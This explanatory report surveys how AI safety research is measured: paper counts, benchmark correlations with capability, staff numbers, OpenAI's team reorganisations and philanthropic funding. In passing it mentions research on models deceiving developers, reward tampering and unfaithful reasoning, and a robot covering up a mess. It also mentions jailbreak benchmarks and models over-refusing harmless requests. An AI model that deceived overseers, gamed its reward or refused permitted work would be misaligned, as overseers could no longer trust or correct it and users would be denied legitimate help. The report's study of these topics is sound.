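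A tracker launched in 2026 uses a narrower definition of safety and a simpler method. Its creators had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model put each paper in one of four classes: the safety of frontier models, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The tracker counts only papers in the first class as safety research.

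### Four papers under two definitions

| Paper | ETO | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a photo of a school bus so that a network calls it an ostrich | Safety | Usually reliability |
| Stopping a credit-scoring system from discriminating by race | Safety | Ethics and fairness |
| Working out how a language model represents facts | Safety | Safety |
| Testing whether a model deceives its developers | Safety | Safety |

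The first paper is the hardest to classify. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts papers in nearly the same four classes as the tracker and states its rules for borderline cases. It treats attacks on a narrow vision model as reliability work and attacks on a large language model as safety work. The tracker includes some robustness work, but it counts only 105 safety papers of any kind from 2020 to 2022. By then there were thousands of papers on fooling neural networks with altered inputs, so the tracker probably leaves out most of those on images.

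This rule affects the trend as well as the total. A researcher who moves from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots may be working on much the same problem, but only the new papers count as safety research. Some of the growth in safety research since 2022 may therefore come from researchers switching to language models.

ETO counts the credit-scoring paper as safety research because ETO assumes that developers don't intend their systems to do anything illegal. But it would usually leave out an article arguing about what fairness means. The third paper counts under both definitions because it studies how a model works. If its aim were to explain to a loan applicant why they were refused, ETO would still call it safety, but Silva and Oduro would call it ethics.

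Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used vocabulary to distinguish safety papers from ethics papers. They listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Each remaining paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by all its matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. Of 6,442 papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. Most papers therefore use the vocabulary of only one field, even where the two fields study similar problems.

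Silva and Oduro object to what the narrow definition leaves out. They used it because frontier developers' safety policies do, and found that none of their 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. As they acknowledge, their rules classify most research on social bias as ethics, so this is partly a result of the definition. But their objection is harder to dismiss for several papers that count as ethics even though they study safety measures. These papers show that toxicity classifiers and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. The narrow definition is useful for measuring how much research addresses catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but it is a poor measure of all research on preventing harm from AI.

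### ETO's count

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The yearly number slightly more than quadrupled, growing by 312% in total or about 33% a year. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, growth of 315%, and the same 2% share. Safety's share didn't rise much because AI research as a whole was also growing quickly. A small rise may not show in these figures, since the two periods share five years and ETO rounds the percentage.

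Safety's share varies by country. Semafor, reporting on the first edition, wrote that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, but only 1% of AI papers by Chinese authors. ETO's data, however, leave out articles published only in Chinese. Safety articles get an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for other AI articles, so safety's share would be about 3.5% if measured by citations instead of articles.

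ETO calls its numbers estimates and warns of false positives, which matter a lot when the topic is rare. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 AI articles are really about safety. If a classifier finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the other 985, it flags 20 in total, or 2%. It mislabels less than 1% of the articles that aren't about safety, yet they make up two fifths of the articles it flags.

ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The yearly number of safety articles grew by 66% in the US, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. ETO's data or its way of attributing articles must have changed since the previous edition, so the increase in the total from 45,000 to 56,000 can't be read as growth. In the previous edition, Americans contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles, or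 about 13,500. Their output was rising, so the count for a later six-year period should have been higher.

### The conference tracker's count

The tracker's creators found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, or 4.2%. Nearly all of them are recent.

| Year | Safety papers | Accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
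| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, by which time researchers had had a full year to write papers about ChatGPT and its rivals. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, but the three conferences have had similar shares, so adding NeurIPS probably won't change it much.

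Silva and Oduro got similar results from 69,290 papers at ten conferences, some of them on language or ethics. By their count, safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This support is only partly independent because both groups used DeepSeek's models to sort papers into similar classes, and the models may make the same mistakes.

To check for such mistakes, Silva and Oduro repeated part of the work with a model from a different family, Gemma. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep a paper for a closer look. The closer look, which asked whether safety or ethics was a main goal or a side note, was harder. The models agreed on 85% of papers, which is less impressive than it sounds because most papers passed and the models would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

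kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of papers. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of the disagreements and agreed with the original model on 29.

The share also depends heavily on how central safety must be for a paper to count. In a generous first pass, 4.6% of all the papers counted as safety papers. After a closer look, the share fell to 3.1%.

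### How 2% and 8.3% can both hold

The tracker's latest figure is higher mostly because it is for 2026, and safety research at these conferences has grown enormously since 2023. From 2019 to 2023, nearly the same years ETO covers, the tracker's creators found 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%. That is less than half of ETO's 2%, as expected from the tracker's narrower definition.

The totals are also very different. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's total is about 2.25 million articles, or 375,000 a year. That total includes much applied work that would never appear at a leading machine learning conference. The tracker's 999 papers from 2026 would make up less than 0.3% of an average year in ETO's data.

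Silva and Oduro's data give an idea of how much the definition of safety affects its share of the same set of papers. In 2025, 1,282 of their 20,160 papers were about safety and 1,213 were about ethics. Counting both would raise the share from 6.4% to 12.4%. ETO's definition would probably give a somewhat different number, since it includes more work on reliability and less on privacy.

A reasonable estimate of safety's share of all English-language AI research up to 2023 is 2%, with safety broadly defined. The 8.3% figure measures the presence of a narrower kind of safety research at the leading conferences. Neither figure measures the dedicated safety field's total output well, since much of it appears in workshop papers, reports and blog posts.

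### What companies publish

Counting papers works least well for the most important companies. Semafor reported that OpenAI didn't appear as a major contributor to AI research in ETO's first edition.

Delaney and colleagues searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the companies' work from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale misuse and accidents. Almost two thirds were about improving human feedback or understanding models' inner workings. Delaney and colleagues didn't count the companies' other papers, so their survey doesn't give safety's share of the total.

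Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did count the rest. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They kept papers that contained words such as "risk", "bias" or "testing", then had a language model remove those that weren't about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, or 12.5% of the total.

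Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

These shares are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include "performance benchmarking", which many people would call capability research. The company figure also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, which accounted for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after credit was divided, while OpenAI and Anthropic had just over 60 each. A single missing paper can matter a lot for a small publisher. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's best-known paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations.

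Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compares safety's share of research at three companies over time. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's list. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and Finke fitted a smooth curve to each company's results. OpenAI's share seemed to be rising and DeepMind's rose slightly, while Anthropic's clearly fell after 2023. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its earlier work.

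Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had missed. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share regardless of how much safety work it does on Gemini. Finke had acknowledged that an item on a list of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's main blog. The samples were so small that the companies' statistical ranges overlapped or nearly did. The decline in Anthropic's safety share could easily be due to where it publishes, so it doesn't justify Finke's conclusion.

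The most serious objection to any count of company papers, raised by one reader, is that frontier developers rarely publish research that would improve their best models, though many still publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues give reasons for keeping some safety work secret as well. But a company whose revenue depends on having a better model than its rivals has a particularly strong reason to keep its improvements to that model secret.

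The effect on the published share is easy to calculate:

published share = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

Here s is safety's real share of a company's research projects, p is the fraction of safety projects that it publishes, and q is the fraction of other projects that it publishes. If a company publishes 8 of its 10 safety projects and 18 of its 90 other projects, safety makes up 8 of its 26 papers, or 31%, though safety's real share is 10%.

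Nobody outside the companies knows what fraction of their safety projects, or of their other projects, they publish. If the companies in Strauss and colleagues' data were twice as likely to publish a safety project as any other, the 16% safety share of their publications would correspond to a real share of just under 9%. The bias toward publishing safety work has probably increased. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep drop in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which may have been due to competition. A company can raise its published safety share by publishing less about capabilities.

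### Safetywashing

All these counts take a paper's stated aim more or less at face value. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, measures how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title refers to the practice of passing off capability gains as safety progress.

They did this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as exam questions and school mathematics, and put the scores on a common scale.
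2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most among the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

For the last step they used Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it is

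correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

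In these results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
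| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

On average, two capability benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.68. The first four safety benchmarks in the table correlated even more strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were highly correlated with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

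The negative correlations are a reminder that capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might rank below GPT-2 on safety because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't.

How closely a model's calibration score tracks its accuracy can depend on which score is used. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on right-or-wrong questions the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the second has 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The first scores better because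 it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a language benchmark, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. This is good advice as long as the past pattern continues. But even if a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capabilities across models, not every improvement on it comes from greater capability. If researchers make a single model repeat fewer misconceptions without improving its other abilities, they have made it safer in that respect, even if larger models also repeat fewer. Ren and colleagues recognise that comparisons on a single model can avoid the problem, but expect researchers to stop making them when under pressure to improve scores.

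The paper also criticises "safety by association", the habit of calling work safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it. This matters for the counts because a language model given only titles and abstracts can hardly distinguish a real safety aim from good presentation. The paper's findings don't justify halving the tracker's 8.3%, however, because Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, not papers, and many safety papers don't rely on any of those benchmarks.

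### Tests of safety benchmarks since 2024

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they dropped as unreliable or too easy. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks on the same subject, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusing harmful requests followed a different pattern, and models that were good at it tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so Ren and colleagues' main result wasn't limited to early chatbots.

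The new results are less favourable to bias benchmarks, most of which Ren and colleagues had found not to track general capability closely. In one question from the BBQ benchmark, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

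A benchmark that is independent of capability isn't necessarily good, either. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. A shared scoring method, such as multiple choice or judging by another model, predicted similar rankings better than a shared property did. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a word like "bias" covers several things.

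In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested four benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each record is safe. Models' official R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 when R-Judge was scored by the proportion of safe records a model correctly called safe. This second correlation had been 0.85 with only the first nine models, so results from a handful of models can be very misleading.

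R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often it is right when it labels a record unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe catches all of them and is right 53% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

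## People who work on safety

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public count, which probably misses many researchers at universities and large companies. Counting people avoids one problem with counting papers, which is that a company can appear more focused on safety just by publishing less about capabilities.

### A count of the field

Stephen McAleese published the count in September 2025, after finding organisations with Google and an AI research tool. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then estimated its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), describing the estimate as an intuitive guess. For large companies, the estimates were meant to cover only teams working full-time on technical safety or on understanding models' inner workings. The total was about 620 FTEs in technical research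 and 489 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. Another version of the count has 604 and 500.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest technical entry, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together, the four frontier developers on the list employ about one in seven of the technical researchers.

McAleese fitted a curve to the data and found that technical FTEs had grown by 21% a year since 2010, doubling about every 3.6 years. But the calculation uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. The curve therefore reflects organisations opening and closing, but not the hiring in between. This method also overstates the size of the early field, so real growth was probably faster than 21%. One reader remembered at most 30 people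 doing this kind of research in 2015, whereas the data show about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

That growth was still slower than the companies' growth. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, though many of the new employees don't do research.

Some errors make the count too high. Apart Research, which runs research competitions, is listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is on the non-technical list with 25 FTEs, but someone there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

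The omissions are probably larger. McAleese counted people at known safety organisations, which leaves out professors who split their time between alignment and ordinary work on language models, and those who work only on safety but don't use the label. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 people in the 2022 count to over 100 in the new one. If later searches keep finding people whom earlier ones missed, the true number could be 50 to 100% higher than the current count, or roughly 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs. Part of the 2016 revision came from the change of method, so this correction may be too big.

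Conference papers also hint at how many academics are missing from McAleese's list. In the data Roytburg and Miller collected for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 1,233 people wrote at least two papers between 2020 and 2025 and used only safety vocabulary. Another 2,328 wrote at least two and used both safety and ethics vocabulary. If these 3,561 people spent a quarter of their time on safety on average, they would make up about 890 FTEs, more than McAleese's technical total. The quarter is only a guess, and some of these people are already on McAleese's list, but even a little part-time work would change the size of the field considerably.

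### Safety staff at four companies

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published a "rough estimate" of staffing at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and reportedly two or three were at xAI.

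Olson's figure for OpenAI, 200, is 13 times McAleese's 15. OpenAI may have hired safety staff in the six months between the two counts, but most of the difference probably comes from whom each count included. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, moderating what users do and writing policy are different jobs. McAleese's figure is close to the 16 people a former employee counted in 2024 as working on the safety of future AGI. Olson's presumably also includes many people who test and protect OpenAI's current products.

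For the four companies together, McAleese's list has 85 technical FTEs, with no entry for xAI. The companies don't say how many of their 11,000 employees do research. If it were a third, the possible safety shares would be:

| Safety staff counted | Share of all 11,000 staff | Share of 3,700 research staff |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 85 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Olson's 373 | 3.4% | 10% |

The bottom right figure is the most generous but also the least consistent, because it compares the 373 with researchers alone, and some of the 373 probably don't do research. The 2.3% for technical research compares similar groups, but it depends on a list that includes only 15 people at OpenAI.

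OpenAI's growth may also be lowering the share of its employees who work on safety. In February, Olson wrote in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* that OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees, twice as many as Anthropic. OpenAI's 200 safety staff would then be about 5% of its workforce. The company planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), and without more safety hiring the share would fall to 2.5%. OpenAI had 770 employees when The Information reported on its growth, apparently in late 2023.

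Companies could replace these guesses with real numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents and how they allocate compute. They could easily add the number of safety staff and define who counts as safety staff.

### Where safety researchers come from

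The oldest part of the field grew out of philosophy and worry about human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both argued that people might be unable to correct a machine much more intelligent than themselves, so people should learn how to control one before building it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, adopted the idea and brought many people into the field. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, and Yudkowsky's institute now works mainly on advocacy.

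Many of these people later worked at or with Anthropic, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

Machine learning researchers got a practical way into the subject in 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper described five problems that people could study in existing systems. It illustrated two of them with a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw one. The other three were supervising a system when checking everything it does is impractical, letting it try new actions without doing damage, and keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can find these problems interesting without believing in superintelligence, and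 McAleese's list now includes university groups from Berkeley to Peking University.

Governments started working on AI safety later. The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, and McAleese lists 25 non-technical FTEs there in addition to its 50 technical ones. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, has another 50.

Many newcomers arrive through training programmes. The best known is MATS, which began in 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It gives participants a mentor, a stipend and about three months for a research project. Other programmes teach engineering skills, and PIBBSS recruits people from fields such as biology and philosophy. Lists of permanent staff leave out trainees' research. If a programme takes 100 people a year for 12 weeks each, they do as much research as about 23 full-time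 staff (100 × 12/52). Mentors usually choose their own participants, so it is probably easier to enter the field by working on an established idea than on a new one.

AI ethics has different roots, in law, sociology and the study of how technology affects society. Its researchers mostly study harm from systems already in use. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that classify gender from photographs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

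### The divide between safety and ethics

Some ethics researchers think safety research on extinction risk takes talent, money and attention away from people AI is already harming. An engineer might object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" don't specify what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller describe both complaints without taking sides, and measure how much safety and ethics researchers work together.

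They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their data, connecting any two who had written a paper together. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. The reason is that a collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher counts against both groups but appears only once in the total. The three percentages fit together if, for every 100 collaborations across the divide, there are about 277 within safety and 215 within ethics:

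- safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 215 / (215 + 100) = 68%
- overall: (277 + 215) / (277 + 215 + 100) = 83.1%

If people chose their co-authors without regard to the divide, only about half of collaborations would be within a group, so the separation is real. But this calculation allows for only two groups, although 51% of the authors in the network had used both vocabularies. It seems either to leave these people out or to assign each of them to one side, and either way the 83.1% figure overstates how cleanly the field splits in two.

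Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the communities is fragile because it depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write papers with many others, as in most sciences. Better evidence of a barrier is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

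*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers study the same problems, which a network of co-authors can't show. It used 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most of them collected from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three of 116 narrow categories of risk. Each paper was classified twice, first using only its own field's categories and then using both fields' categories, so that an ethics paper could be assigned a safety category.

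Some topics appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers covered software that manages workers, and people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. Safety papers covered outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Both fields covered poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and models that nobody can explain, but often with different aims. On governance, for example, ethics papers mostly dealt with who is liable when a system does harm, while safety papers focused more on keeping the system reliable.

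Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The two fields have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. This could reflect a real change in interests, or it could be because both fields now cover language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest it could also be because researchers use AI tools that make their prose more alike.

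The new data make the divide between safety and ethics researchers look more social than intellectual, at least on the topics they share. The data are weaker evidence of how large the overlap is, because one person did the classification and the ethics papers came only from specialist conferences. Including ethics researchers in a headcount would add many people who work on problems that safety researchers also study, along with many who don't.

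### Dissolved teams and departures at OpenAI

OpenAI has dissolved or reorganised its safety teams several times. It announced the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged it a large amount of computing power. The team lasted less than a year, according to Fortune (2024). Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

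*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. His figures are not official, and he was not a neutral source, since he had left in April and was a critic of the company. But the article names eight of the people who had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

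OpenAI's team preparing for AGI closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered his resignation as one of a series of departures. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader became the company's "chief futurist", according to the technology news site TNW.

Later in 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation into its research organisation, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo quoted by WIRED, writing that the company was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. OpenAI also said the change would give safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

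In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether to call the new arrangement a team.

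### Did the work stop or move?

OpenAI's explanation is plausible in principle, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems earlier than a separate group that sees it just before release. Kokotajlo himself also told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment staff moved to teams where they could do similar work. But safety staff may then report to someone who also has to get the model finished, and research with no use in the next product becomes easy to postpone.

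Some people who leave OpenAI's safety staff take jobs at other AI companies, so their moves don't reduce the industry's safety staff. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, though Schulman then moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that Lilian Weng, another former head of safety at OpenAI, had also joined, as the newsletter Obsolete reported. More recently, Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress, also joined Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026).

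Anthropic has lost people as well. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both companies publicly quit within about a week in February. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits his post with starting a surge of public attention. Resignations like these are evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but they are poor evidence of how many people work on safety, because newspapers don't report it when a company hires a safety researcher.

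The best evidence would be a list of everyone on a dissolved team, showing what each person was working on a year later and how much of their time they spent on it. Suppose that 14 members of a team of 30 leave and the other 16 join product teams, where they spend half their time on their old research. The company can truthfully say that most of the team is still there, but the research has gone from 30 full-time equivalents to 8. If the 16 kept working full-time on the same problems and the company hired 14 replacements, the research would still have 30 full-time equivalents, even though the team no longer existed.

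It would also help to know whether safety staff can still get computing power for their experiments, and how often their objections delay or change a release. If OpenAI's account is right, safety staff should be changing decisions earlier and more often since the merger. The critics would expect long-term projects to be ending and the remaining staff to be working mostly on the next launch. Public statements can't settle this, partly because former employees aren't always free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign strict agreements not to criticise it.

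Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with such access could check what happened to a team after a reorganisation, and they would be most useful at OpenAI, where the reorganisations have taken place.

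## Money for safety and money for capability

Philanthropists gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The ratio of philanthropic giving to Anthropic's spending doesn't mean much, because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving customers and the philanthropic total includes policy work, training courses and conferences. The philanthropic total also leaves out companies' own safety spending, which may be the largest part of all spending on safety.

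### What philanthropists give

The figures below cover eleven funders and count only their giving to AI safety. They come mostly from public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements, and many are rough.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
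| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funds | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The $400 million for AI is the sum of the public grants from two of its funds, one for advanced AI and one for all global catastrophic risks. It therefore probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI, and it leaves out any that Coefficient hasn't published.

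The 2026 column is even less certain. The total on the website of Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the $350 million depends on a similar rise in the second half. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes this year, and the $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to what it calls AI resilience. Associated Press (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, would run that programme. It covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, so a strict definition of safety research would exclude much of it.

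Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funds, and another of the four makes grants through a third. Lightcone Commons gets its money from several donors who also give in other ways. Even if every dollar from Lightcone and the four smaller funds were already counted in another row, removing the repeats would lower the 2026 total by only 2.4%.

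Adding up recipients' announcements as well would be a worse mistake, because it could count the same money twice. For example, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced its 2025 fundraising in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI's main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so much of the $30 million is probably in the table already.

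FAR.AI's announcement also shows why it is hard to separate funding for technical research from other funding. The organisation plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops, but it doesn't say how much money each will get. One could estimate the technical share of the $554 million total by assuming that it matches the technical share of the field's staff. Stephen McAleese counted 620 technical staff among 1,109 full-time equivalents, or 56%, which would put technical funding at about $310 million. A more cautious approach is to count only money that funders set aside for technical work. Coefficient's call for technical proposals in early 2025 had a budget of about $40 million and a Schmidt Sciences programme had $10 million, but this leaves out the many technical grants that funders make in other ways.

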